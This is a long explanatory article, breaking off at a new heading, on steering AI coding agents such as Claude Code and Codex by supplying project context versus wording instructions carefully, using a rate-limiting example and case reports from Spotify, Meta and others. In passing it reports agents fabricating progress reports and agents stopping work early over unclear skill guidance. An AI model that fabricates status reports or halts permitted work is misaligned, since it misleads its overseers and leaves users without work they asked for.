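# Supplying context versus careful instruction wording for steering AI coding agents

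## What a coding agent reads, and how context differs from wording

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it determines that a programming task is finished. Two widely used examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. People steer these agents mostly with text. To improve that text, they can add information about the project, such as how its code is laid out, what already exists and what its design guidelines require, or they can phrase the instruction more carefully without adding information. Developers disagree about which deserves the effort, and some think that automatic checks on the agent's work matter more than either.

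For example, a developer at a company that runs a web API, an interface through which other programs fetch and change its data, might type "Add rate limiting to the API." Rate limiting means refusing requests from a client that sends too many in a short time. The developer doesn't mention that the project already has a limiter, `throttle.py`, which protects the login page. Nor does the developer mention the team's design guideline, kept on an internal wiki, which requires every limit to use that module and count requests per customer key.

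### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context.

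Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into three phases that blend together: gathering context, acting and verifying. For the request "fix the failing tests", it lists six steps: running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant source files, reading them, editing them and running the tests again. The agent would take similar steps for the rate-limiting request. It would search for where the API defines its routes, read a few files, settle on a plan, write code, run the tests and look at the result. Whether it opens `throttle.py` depends on what it searches for, because a search for "rate limit" can miss a module that uses only the word "throttle".

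Everything the model can use at one step has to fit in its context window. Bolin defines the window as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, for one call to the model. (Tokens are the units in which models process text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Codex resends the whole history at every step, so the prompt grows as the agent works. Anthropic offers windows of a million tokens on its recent models, but long sessions can still fill them.

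When that happens, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a summary. Claude Code then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but a detail that the developer typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. For example, the instruction "count per customer key", typed in the third message of a long session, may be missing by the time the agent writes the code that needs it.

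### Where instructions come from

The user's message is often the shortest part of what the model reads. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow rules, distinguishes six instruction surfaces, the places from which instructions reach the agent. The table lists them in order, with invented contents for the API project.

| Surface | Who writes it | What it might hold |
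|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The maker of the agent; users usually cannot edit it | How to edit files and report results |
| System prompt | Whoever sets the agent up for a team or product | "Never print secrets." |
| Tool descriptions | The authors of each tool | What the shell tool does and which arguments it takes |
| Skill descriptions | The authors of skills, packets of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them | When to use the deployment checklist |
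| Context file | The project's maintainers | "Every limit uses `throttle.py`." |
| User's message | The person at the keyboard | "Add rate limiting to the API." |

Harnesses differ from this scheme in their details. Codex puts the contents of its context file and a description of the local environment into the same list of inputs as the user's message (InfoQ, 2026). Claude Code sends its context file as a user message after the system prompt. It also inserts reminders during the session, so an agent may follow a rule that nobody on the project wrote, such as adding a co-author line to every commit.

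Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives a representative figure of 4,200 tokens for Claude Code's core system prompt, which the user never sees. It adds 280 tokens for the working environment, 120 for tool names and 450 for skill descriptions. The developer's six words are therefore added to about 5,000 tokens, not counting any context files.

When two instructions conflict, their position in the prompt does not settle which one wins. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, text that a user places in the system prompt through an "output style" carries more weight than a context file. Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places and ran nine older models 916 times. System prompts, context files and user messages tied for first place, with a mean rank of 2.22, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56. The pilot used only four invented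 conflicts, and three of the nine models did not reproduce the ordering exactly when fitted separately, so it supports little more than a tendency. Still, it gives little reason to think that a user's message overrides the context file just because it comes last.

### Context files and their spread

A context file is a text file in a project's repository that the harness loads at the start of a session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and most other agents share the AGENTS.md format. The short sample on the AGENTS.md site lists the commands that install, start and test the project, along with style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. Van der Lee (2026), in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow*, recommends filling the file with things the agent cannot work out from the code, including decisions specific to the project. One of van der Lee's own first rules banned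 Combine, an Apple programming framework, from new code. An agent would not know this from general expertise in Apple's tools, because the framework works well and the ban is a local choice.

OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025. By December, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, according to OpenAI (2025), which that month handed the format to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Claude Code kept to its own file, CLAUDE.md, until 18 September 2026, when it began reading AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, according to the announcement quoted by Sarajčić (2026) in *I don't want AGENTS.md*. Sarajčić opposes the format altogether, arguing that planning, coding and reviewing agents should not receive the same instructions. A writer on the Agentic AI Foundation's own blog cautions that "adoption isn't evidence", and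 researchers dispute whether context files help.

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the agent will strictly follow the loaded file, especially if its instructions are vague or conflicting.

### From "prompt engineering" to "context engineering"

For several years, the common name for getting good results from a language model was "prompt engineering". In January 2023 Riley Goodside, a specialist in it, proposed dividing the subject into "context engineering" (selecting and preparing relevant material) and "prompt programming" (writing clear instructions). The term "context engineering" resurfaced in June 2025, when Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, said he preferred it to "prompt engineering" and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected these remarks on a blog, expected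 the new term to last, partly because most people had come to hear "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) defines prompt engineering as methods for writing and organising instructions, and context engineering as choosing everything that enters the context window, including the instructions. In *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Böckeler (2026) quotes a colleague's shorter definition of context engineering: "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result."

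These later definitions suit people who build agents, because they have to manage the whole context window. They are less useful for comparing the two ways of steering, because if context is every token the model reads, rewording a sentence is context engineering too. Goodside's older split keeps information and phrasing separate, so it is still possible to ask which helps more.

### A test, and four versions of one request

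The split can be made into a test. If a change to the text gives the agent a fact about the project that it could not otherwise have had, the change is one of context. If only the phrasing changes, it is one of wording. A practical way to apply the test is to ask whether a competent programmer who had never seen the project could have made the revision. Here are four versions of the developer's request:

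- (a) Add rate limiting to the API.
- (b) Implement rate limiting across the whole API, so that it refuses requests from any client that sends too many in a short time. Edit the code; do not stop at a plan.
- (c) Add rate limiting to the API. The module `throttle.py` already limits login attempts. Under our design guideline, every limit uses that module and counts requests per customer key.
- (d) The text of (b), followed by the last two sentences of (c).

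With version (a), the agent relies on its searches and on what it does by default when given no relevant rule. It may find `throttle.py` and reuse it, which would work well, or it may equally write a second limiter that counts requests by network address, which is reasonable in general but wrong here.

Version (b) passes the stranger's test, so it is a change of wording. It can prevent a misreading, such as protecting a single route or handing back a proposal where the developer wanted code. It cannot tell the agent about customer keys. No rephrasing of the original sentence could, because the fact was never in it. (Wording can help indirectly. A stranger could also have written "look for an existing limiter first", and an agent that obeys will probably find the module on its own. But the guideline is on a wiki that the agent cannot open, and no amount of searching the repository will produce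 it.)

Version (c) supplies both missing facts, so it can prevent the duplicate limiter and the wrong way of counting. The request is as terse as before, and an agent that tends to cover one route and stop may still do so.

Version (d) deals with both problems but leaves others. Like the other versions, it doesn't say how many requests are too many, so the agent has to ask or pick a number. The guideline also may not state everything its writers meant. If they never intended to limit the company's own monitoring service, which calls the API constantly, an agent that applies the written rule to every client will lock the monitor out. Version (d) is also still text that a model has to interpret. Böckeler warns of an "illusion of control" for this reason, since good context makes a useful result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

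The words "could not otherwise have had" are sometimes hard to apply. The wiki guideline clearly fits them, but `throttle.py` is in the repository, so strictly speaking the agent could have had it all along. It seems best to count a pointer to the module as context anyway, since it adds a project fact to the window that was not there before. The pointer's value varies, because it only saves a search if the agent would have found the file, but changes the code if the agent would have missed it.

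### Hard cases

A reason attached to a rule often supplies facts, which makes it context rather than wording, even though the rule itself stays the same. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) compares the bare instruction "Use this response shape" with an explanation that client programs read the error code, the error message is for display, and detailed error traces stay in internal logs. Someone who knows those three facts can work out how to handle a new kind of error, which the bare instruction doesn't help with. In the API project, "because we run four servers, and separate counters would each allow the full limit" is context, while "because this is very important to us" is wording, since it conveys nothing about the project. Researchers have tested how attaching a reason affects compliance, and their results are easier to interpret when we know which kind of reason they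 attached.

Worked examples also differ in whether they supply project facts. Anthropic counts examples among the components of context, alongside tools and message history. An example copied from the login code would give the agent facts about the project, namely how this team calls its limiter and what error it returns. An invented example that only illustrates a rule already stated adds none. Examples also show more than intended. A snippet meant to show how to name a function also shows an error format and a way of writing tests, and the agent may copy all of it.

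A change to a rule in a context file can be a change of context, wording or surface, despite the file's name. Adding "every limit uses `throttle.py`" to AGENTS.md for the first time changes the context because it gives the agent a fact. Rewriting the line as "NEVER create a second limiter" mostly changes the wording. Moving the unchanged line from AGENTS.md to the user's message changes only the surface it appears on. Huang and colleagues built their conflict pilot around this third kind of change, moving a rule while keeping its meaning fixed.

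Advice on writing instructions often mixes up context and wording. Anthropic recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly", and "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/" over "Keep files organized". It offers both under the heading of effective writing, and both are probably sound advice. But the concrete versions also add facts about the project, namely the indentation width and the location of the API handlers. If an experiment found that they worked better than the vague versions, researchers could not attribute the improvement to wording alone.

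### Three outcomes

Studies of coding agents measure at least three different things, and a change that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Task success is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes the tests that define the task, so a task can count as a success even when the agent breaks a guideline. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a minute, and the test sends 101 from one client and expects the last to fail. An agent that breaks the guideline by ignoring `throttle.py` and keeping a new counter in each server's memory will still pass, because the test runs on one server. The company has four servers in production, each with its own counter, so a client whose requests are spread evenly among them can send 400 a minute.

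Rule compliance is the share of cases in which an agent follows a rule that applies. Huang and colleagues measure it by judging each rule separately as pass, fail or not applicable, based on what the agent did during the run. High compliance does not show that a rule had any effect, because the agent might have found and reused `throttle.py`, for example, without any guideline. They therefore report a separate score for rules that run against the models' default behaviour.

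A run consumes tokens, time and money, and resending the history makes the token count climb quickly. If the first prompt holds *P* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then after *n* steps the harness has sent *nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in all. With a 5,000-token start and 1,000 tokens added per step, 30 steps send 585,000 tokens. A 2,000-token context file would add 60,000. Providers reduce the added computation by reusing earlier work when the beginning of a prompt has not changed, which is why Codex keeps each old prompt intact at the front of the next one.

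The extra text can also reduce the total number of tokens the agent reads. A 20-token line that names `throttle.py` adds 600 tokens over those 30 steps. If that line spares the agent a search at step five that would have added 3,000 tokens of unrelated code to the history, the agent reads 3,000 fewer tokens at each of the 25 steps that follow.

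## The case for supplying project information

Several companies that build coding agents, or run them at scale, advise users to put most of their effort into information. Their reasoning comes down to four steps, though none of them states it quite so baldly:

1. A capable model already understands a plainly worded request.
2. What it lacks is knowledge of the particular project.
3. Rephrasing a request cannot add a fact that the request leaves out.
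4. So anyone who wants better work from an agent should mostly supply information.

The claim about plain requests rests largely on the agent makers' own experience. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide for Codex users, says the agent is useful even when the prompt "isn't perfect". It says the "biggest unlock" in a large repository is the right task context and a clear structure for the request, though it also says that clear prompting makes results more reliable. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted passage told the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. The replacement tells it to write code that reads like the code around it, so the model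 now has to look in the repository to decide how to comment.

Training on public code teaches a model a lot about programming, but it doesn't cover what one team agreed last spring. Birgitta Böckeler, who writes about coding agents for the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that an agent has "no organisational memory" and cannot tell which conventions are "load-bearing" and which are just habit. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months, with Codex writing every line. The team concluded that anything the agent can't access while running, including Google Docs, chat threads and what people know but haven't written down, "effectively doesn't exist". When the agent failed, the engineers looked for a missing tool, abstraction or document and had Codex add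 it to the repository. They almost never fixed a failure by making the agent try harder.

An agent can search or ask for missing information only if it notices that something is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026) examines a failure in which the agent needed to know about an agreement between two components that did not appear in the requirement, the function signature or the dependency source code. Nothing the agent had read gave it a reason to investigate further. It submitted well-formed code with full confidence, and the code failed every test. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described asking colleagues why they had written something a certain way, whereas "the model has no way to ask". Some teams in that study configured their agents to pause instead of guessing. That should help when information is obviously missing, but much less when a plausible guess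 is available.

The claim about rephrasing is nearly a truism, as the rate-limiting request showed, but besides these three premises, the conclusion requires that missing facts cause a large share of the failures people care about. That is an empirical question, and the results of controlled tests are discouraging. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) traced near-misses to a lack of skill, and *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) found no consistent gain from fixed knowledge inputs. Meta (2026) responds to earlier research of this kind by noting that it used projects such as Django, which are already in models' training data. Meta's own code is proprietary, and its conventions appear in no model's training data.

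### Spotify's background agent

Spotify has published a candid account of supplying information to its coding agent, Honk. Honk makes the same kind of change across many repositories and opens pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can review before merging. Spotify had already automated simple maintenance, but any moderately complex migration still took many human hours, according to its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025).

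Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes problems with the company's first home-built agent, which took a prompt and a list of files that the user chose with a search command. A broad search pattern, such as one matching every Java file, could overwhelm the context window, while a narrow one left out code the agent needed. When a task involved changing a method and then every place that called it, the agent often ran out of its ten turns. It also tended to lose track of the original task as the context window filled.

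Spotify then moved to Claude Code and had used it for about 50 migrations by the time it published this account. The agent could search the repository it was working on, but Spotify withheld its own code-search and documentation tools because every extra tool made the results harder to predict. Users therefore had to condense the relevant context into the prompt.

The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes what happened when a context file left out needed information. A data team was retiring two datasets that directly fed about 1,800 data pipelines, and each pipeline had to switch to new versions whose fields did not always match the old ones. The team first had Claude turn a migration guide for human engineers into a context file. The guide was not comprehensive enough, so Honk, Spotify's coding agent, guessed how old fields corresponded to new ones, often wrongly.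 The team then added tables of every mapping to the file and began to see solid performance in most of the target repositories. It also listed fields that needed human judgement, which Honk was to leave unchanged with a comment linking to the guide. The team rolled out 240 automated pull requests and estimated that it had saved ten engineering weeks.

Spotify gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown, but supplying the field mappings almost certainly caused it. A field mapping is a fact about two datasets, and Honk had no other way to get it. Honk also couldn't check its guesses, because these repositories rarely had tests that ran at build time. A third kind of pipeline used a framework called Scio, and its code varied so much between teams that a comprehensive prompt became unwieldy. Spotify gave up on automating those migrations for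 the time being.

Spotify's account only partly supports this view. The company also reports that "writing prompts is hard" and advises users to describe the desired end state, say when the agent should not act and request one change at a time. Some of that advice requires no knowledge of the project. Spotify also admitted that it was still "flying mostly by intuition", with no structured way to compare prompts.

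### Which errors each kind of information prevents

Information about *project structure* helps an agent find every place that needs a change. The benchmark *WideSWE* (2026) has 120 tasks spanning 253 target repositories. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol finished the work in at least one repository in 83% of tasks, but agents often left the rest undone. In some failures, the agent never recognised that another repository needed a change, and a map of the system might prevent that. In others, it inspected the repository and wrongly decided that nothing was needed, which a map probably would not prevent. In *CrossSWE* (2026), incompatible interfaces between repositories were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 44.2% of GPT's unsuccessful runs and 41.2% of Claude's. In the API project, the useful line might be "The mobile app is in another repository and reads our error codes." Without it,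 an agent could invent a new error for refused requests and break the app.

*Relevant code* prevents duplicates, such as a second limiter beside `throttle.py`, and mismatches. At Meta, one stage of a data pipeline gives a field a temporary name and a later stage renames it. An agent that has seen only one stage can use the wrong name, and code generation then fails silently. Existing code also serves as an example for the agent. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that Claude does better when it has plenty of consistent code to look at, and measurably worse in the company's more fragmented codebases. The OpenAI team found that Codex copied poor patterns as readily as good ones, and for a while its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

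*Documentation* matters most when a library has changed since the model was trained. The web framework Next.js ships a notice for agents headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know", reproduced in Next.js' *AI agents*. It warns that interfaces and file structure may differ from the training data and directs the agent to guides installed with the framework, which match the version in use. *BeyondSWE* (2026) points out that a pattern that is correct for a newer release can be wrong for the older one a project has fixed on. An agent that finds excellent documentation on the web can therefore still write code that doesn't run, if that documentation covers a different version.

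*Design guidelines and past decisions* explain things that the code leaves out or misrepresents. Meta's pipeline contains dozens of values labelled "deprecated", which normally means they should be removed, but removing them would break compatibility with the system's stored or transmitted data. An agent asked to tidy up would have every reason to delete them, and reading the code more closely would only give it more reason, whereas one sentence from an engineer prevents the error. Meta found more than 50 such non-obvious patterns that nobody had written down.

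Meta used over 50 specialised agents to read the pipeline's 4,100 files and write 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with these files used roughly 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta reports no matching figure for how often the finished code was correct.

### How the information reaches the agent

The simplest method is to load the information in advance from a context file, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look for it. But the text then stays in context at every step of every session, including sessions that don't need it. Anthropic's *Best practices* therefore proposes cutting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* suggests keeping commands, known traps, hard constraints, "we use X, not Y" decisions, and a three-sentence description of the architecture, and leaving out anything obvious from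 the file tree.

The agent can also find information by searching. It runs a text search, reads the matching lines, opens the most relevant-looking files and follows references from there. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) favors this over retrieving passages from a prebuilt index, because a search reads the current code, while an index can return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago.

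Searching takes time and tokens, though. A common function name can return thousands of matches, and the agent may open many files to learn which one matters. A language server, the program behind "go to definition" in code editors, narrows the results to references to the same function. The agent can also give the search to a subagent, a second instance of the model with its own context window. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens exploring and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A good starting point also helps. OpenAI's *Prompting guide* recommends narrowing the search to a few files or packages, even though Codex is good at locating code by itself.

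Some material falls between these two because someone has prepared it in advance but the agent reads it only when needed. According to Anthropic, only a skill's name and description load at the start, and the full text loads when Claude or the user invokes the skill. Lopopolo's team did something similar with plain files, using an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, specifications, and plans with their decision logs.

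Suppose the API team writes a 1,000-token guide to its limiter, with a 50-token description, and a typical session has 30 steps. If the guide is loaded in advance, it adds 30,000 tokens to every session. If it is a skill instead, the description adds 1,500 tokens to every session, and opening the guide at step five adds another 25,000. If one session in ten needs the guide, and the agent opens it only then, the skill adds an average of 4,000 tokens per session. But if the agent fails to open the guide in that one session, the team saves tokens but the agent works without the information it needs.

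Agents do fail in this way. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested agents on new features of Next.js, which Vercel develops. Agents did no better with the documentation packaged as a skill than with no documentation. Explicit instructions to use the skill raised the pass rate to at most 79%. Placing an eight-kilobyte index of the documentation directly in AGENTS.md raised it to 100%. The Next.js team attributes the difference to agents often not recognising when to search for documentation. The most successful arrangement was a hybrid, because the harness always loaded an index rather than the full documentation.

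It also matters what triggers the loading. In *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Böckeler separates material that the model chooses to load from material that a human calls up or the harness inserts at a fixed point. Letting the model choose allows unsupervised work but makes it uncertain whether the material will be loaded. A rule tied to file paths removes some of that uncertainty, because the harness loads it whenever the agent opens a matching file. The API team could tie its guideline to the folder of API routes, so that an agent opening a file there would receive it even without searching for a limiter.

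### One codebase with 26,000 lines of context

Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, took this approach much further than most projects do. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, used Claude Code to generate all of the code for a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in C#. The project took 70 days of part-time work, with 283 sessions and 2,801 human prompts.

The written context grew to about 26,200 lines, roughly one for every four lines of code, in three tiers:

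- A "constitution" of about 660 lines loads in every session. It holds conventions, build commands, known failures and a table showing which specialist to consult for which files.
- Nineteen files define specialist agents, for areas such as networking. More than half of each file consists of facts about the project.
- Thirty-four documents, most of them describing one subsystem each, stay outside the prompt until an agent retrieves them.

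Most of this project information came from failures. When Vasilopoulos had to explain the same thing repeatedly, or a debugging session made no progress, the explanation was saved in a file.

The first of the paper's four case studies is about saved games. Permanent data belongs on disk and temporary data in memory, and a mistake can make a temporary bonus permanent or wipe out a player's gold. Agents consulted the document describing this scheme in 74 sessions. They built five later features that involved saved data, and no save-related bugs appeared.

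In the second, the game's shop sent all its network messages by a method that can lose some of them, so players who missed a "close" message still saw the shop on their screens. Sending everything reliably used too much bandwidth on cursor movements. Vasilopoulos worked out by trial and error which messages needed which method, then recorded the answer in 126 lines. The next feature with the same problem worked on the first attempt.

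The third began when a search for documentation on the item-drop system returned nothing. Before changing the code, the agent read about ten source files and wrote the missing document, which Vasilopoulos then used to plan the change.

The last was a bug that made players' machines compute different results for the same event. One debugging session filled the context window five times and involved 84 edits. A networking specialist agent, with about 915 lines of instructions and project knowledge, found three faults that five earlier attempts had missed. It recommended replacing time with a shot count in the calculation, and that change fixed the bug.

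Vasilopoulos makes no causal claims, and each case has another possible explanation. The repaired shop code was already in the repository by the time the second networked feature was built, so an agent might have copied the pattern without the document. Vasilopoulos used the networking specialist after narrowing the problem through logs, and a fresh agent without the 915 lines might have done as well. The item-drop document contained little that an agent couldn't have read in the source, so its main benefit was probably to save later agents the reading. Vasilopoulos was also learning throughout, chose the four cases for their variety and never built the same features without the documents.

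A case like this can show that one person can keep such a system running, how the documents came to be used and how much effort they took, but not how much worse the project would have gone with only the constitution. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a larger case, a research codebase of 633,446 lines developed almost entirely through Claude Code over eight months, with a searchable memory of documents and past sessions. This case suggests the approach can last longer than 70 days, but it also has only one human operator and no comparison project.

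### Staleness, irrelevant material and upkeep

Advocates of supplying information acknowledge its drawbacks. Vasilopoulos calls out-of-date specifications the primary failure mode. One combat document still referred to fields that the project had replaced, so an agent connected the damage calculation to the old path. The code looked correct, and only testing exposed the error. Meta says that context that decays is worse than none. This is consistent with the case for supplying information, because an agent that has no way to know a fact can't tell when it is out of date either.

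Accurate advice can also stop being useful when the model changes. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to break every refactoring into single-file changes. The rule may have kept an older model on track, but it would stop a newer one from making coordinated edits that it handles well. The company recommends reviewing the whole configuration every three to six months.

Irrelevant material is a risk even when it is true. Anthropic says it aims for "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" because models use information less reliably as the input grows. Search can add irrelevant material, and *BeyondSWE* reports cases in which it returned authoritative sources on unrelated subjects because of shared keywords. A team that adds a paragraph after every failure will eventually make important lines, such as the one about customer keys, easy to miss.

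Somebody also has to maintain the project information. Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week on this, including a review of every document every two weeks. Larger organisations automate much of the work. Lopopolo's team runs automatic checks on its documentation's links and structure, and a "doc-gardening" agent looks for passages that no longer match the code. At Meta, automated jobs check file paths and repair stale references every few weeks. Agents also reviewed and scored Meta's original files, and three rounds of their criticism raised the quality score from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Because agents awarded the scores, a local fact that no engineer had ever written down could be missing from the files without lowering the score.

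## The case for careful wording

A team could give an agent access to all of its documents without telling the agent what to do. Code and documentation describe the project as it is, but not what the developer wants changed, how far the change should go, which goal takes priority when two conflict, or when to stop. Someone has to state those things, and people who favour careful wording think a lot of bad agent work comes from stating them badly.

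Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, argues for careful wording in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Shihipar compares prompts, skills and context to a map, and the codebase to the territory. Wherever the map leaves something out, the agent guesses what the user wants, and longer tasks involve more guesses. Shihipar calls Fable the first model where the quality of the work depends mainly on the user's ability to clarify these unknowns. Better models still need careful instructions because people give them longer jobs, so a vague sentence affects more work before anyone looks at the result.

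### Requests with several reasonable readings

A request is underspecified when several different results would fit its words but the user would accept only some of them. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) calls a request ambiguous when *H*\*, the set of correct programs, is a proper subset of *H*, the set of programs that fit the request. For example, if a request says to increment a number but doesn't give the amount, a program that adds 1 and a program that adds 5 both fit.

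Context often solves the problem by ruling out programs that don't suit the project, but sometimes it can't. Suppose the API project has public routes, which customers call, and admin routes, which only the company's staff use. "Add rate limiting to the API" could mean both or only the public ones. The agent can read all the code for both, along with the guideline about `throttle.py`, and still not know which the developer meant. Reading more code can even add to the uncertainty, because an agent that never opened the admin folder would see only one possible meaning.

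The developer can settle the matter by adding "public routes only". Those words record a decision that exists only in the developer's head, so a stranger to the project could not have supplied them, and an agent could not find the decision by searching the documentation. Adding them is therefore more than a change of phrasing, though they aren't a fact about the codebase either. Advocates of careful wording reasonably count such decisions on their side, but this makes their best argument one about which decisions an instruction states, and only partly about how it is phrased.

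### What the agent makers advise

Anthropic's guide to its current models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends treating Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the team's norms. It suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has minimal context, because if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. Small differences in phrasing can matter. When a user asks "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude sometimes only suggests changes, but it edits the function when told "Change this function to improve its performance." Neither request contains any information about the project, so the difference comes from the wording.

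Anthropic also reports larger effects from instructions that require no knowledge of the project. According to its *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, telling the model to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even in tests meant to provoke them. Claude already ran independent tool calls in parallel at a high rate, and another short block of instructions raises that rate to about 100%. Anthropic gives no starting figure for either result. Both results concern how the agent works and reports, not whether its code is correct or follows a project's design guidelines.

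OpenAI pays particular attention to where the agent's authority ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends stating when the task is finished, which actions are safe, and when the agent may hand back to the user. It should take much less doubt to make an agent check before deleting a file than before running a search. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* offers a compact policy along these lines:

- If the user asks for an explanation, review or plan, the agent inspects the material and reports without changing anything.
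- If the user asks for a change or a fix, the agent edits the relevant local files and runs non-destructive checks without asking first.
- The agent asks for confirmation before writing to external systems, destroying anything, buying anything or materially widening the task.

For coding with GPT-5.5, OpenAI also recommends explicitly stating acceptance criteria and expected tests. An agent can find a project's test suite, but not whether passing it is enough for the developer.

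### Literal readers and contradictory instructions

The companies advise precision mainly because recent models follow instructions more exactly. In 2025 Anthropic warned that users who liked earlier models going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, that model does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another, particularly at lower effort settings. A user who wants the same format in every section should therefore write "every section".

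Anthropic gives an example from code review in which a team's prompt tells the reviewing agent to report only high-severity issues. Sonnet 5 follows this instruction more faithfully than earlier models did, so it may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it judges too minor. The team sees fewer bugs in the reports and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them. More documentation about the project would not fix this, but rewording the prompt could. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding, with a severity and a confidence level, and filtering the list afterwards. If the agent has to filter as it goes, the prompt should replace a word like "important" with a usable threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a test failure or a misleading result.

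Contradictions also do more harm when a model follows instructions exactly. OpenAI warns that they can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them instead of picking one instruction at random. In its example, a prompt for a medical booking assistant forbids scheduling without the patient's recorded consent, but a later line tells the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest slot that day without contacting the patient. OpenAI considers the conflict resolved once the assistant is told to assign the slot after informing the patient. But informing patients is not the same as having their consent, so the revised prompt still contains a contradiction, which shows that contradictions are easy to miss even for people looking for them.

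Conflicting instructions are probably harder to avoid in files that several people edit over months, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns about them in AGENTS.md. With GPT-6 Astra, conflicting or unclear guidance in a skill can make the agent pause and stop work early. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* therefore "strongly" recommends auditing every instruction file the model can access. It also suggests stating that the user's instructions override a skill's, and asking the agent to quote the line that made it stop.

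Careful wording does not have to be long or emphatic. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used to tell models to be "THOROUGH" and get the "FULL picture" before replying. This helped older models, but on small tasks it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had, so Cursor softened the language. Anthropic likewise advises changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when..." for some models. OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs with GPT-5.6. It treats those ranges as indicating the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

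These reversals also weaken the case, because they suggest that good phrasing doesn't last. Anthropic now publishes nine guides for its current models. Asking the model to verify its answer reliably catches errors on most of them but makes Claude Opus 5 check too much. A fact like "we count requests per customer key" stays true whichever model is used. Some behaviour barely responds to wording. At medium effort and above, Claude Fable 5.2 still deliberates when told not to, and Anthropic advises lowering the effort setting instead.

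### One guideline, rewritten

Suppose the API team's design guidelines include the line "Handle errors consistently." An agent could follow it in many incompatible ways. The table shows how to turn it into a rule, one change at a time.

| Change | The guideline now reads | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Name the action | "When a route rejects a request, return an error response." | The option of writing the problem to a log and returning an empty result |
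| Name the standard | "When a route rejects a request, return the response built by `api_error()`." | The risk that the agent copies the format of whichever route it opened first |
| Set the scope | "When a route you add or change rejects a request, return the response built by `api_error()`. Leave other routes as they are." | The risk that a one-route task turns into a rewrite of forty old routes |
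| Add the exception | The same text, then: "Exception: the payment webhook reports success even for events it discards, because the payment provider resends anything we reject." | The risk that an agent obeys the rule and causes the same events to arrive over and over |

(A webhook is a route that another company's system calls to report an event.)

Only the first change passes the stranger's test, so most of what looks like better wording here is added content. The function's name and the fact that the payment provider tends to resend are context. The scope is a decision, since the team could just as well have wanted every old route converted.

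I think this helps the case for careful wording more than it hurts it.

The team already had these facts but left them out because "consistently" seemed complete. To write a precise sentence, someone has to ask what the errors should be consistent with, and no agent could have guessed the answer. The finished rule covers a route that rejects a request but still doesn't cover one that fails because its database is down.

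### Programs that rewrite the instructions

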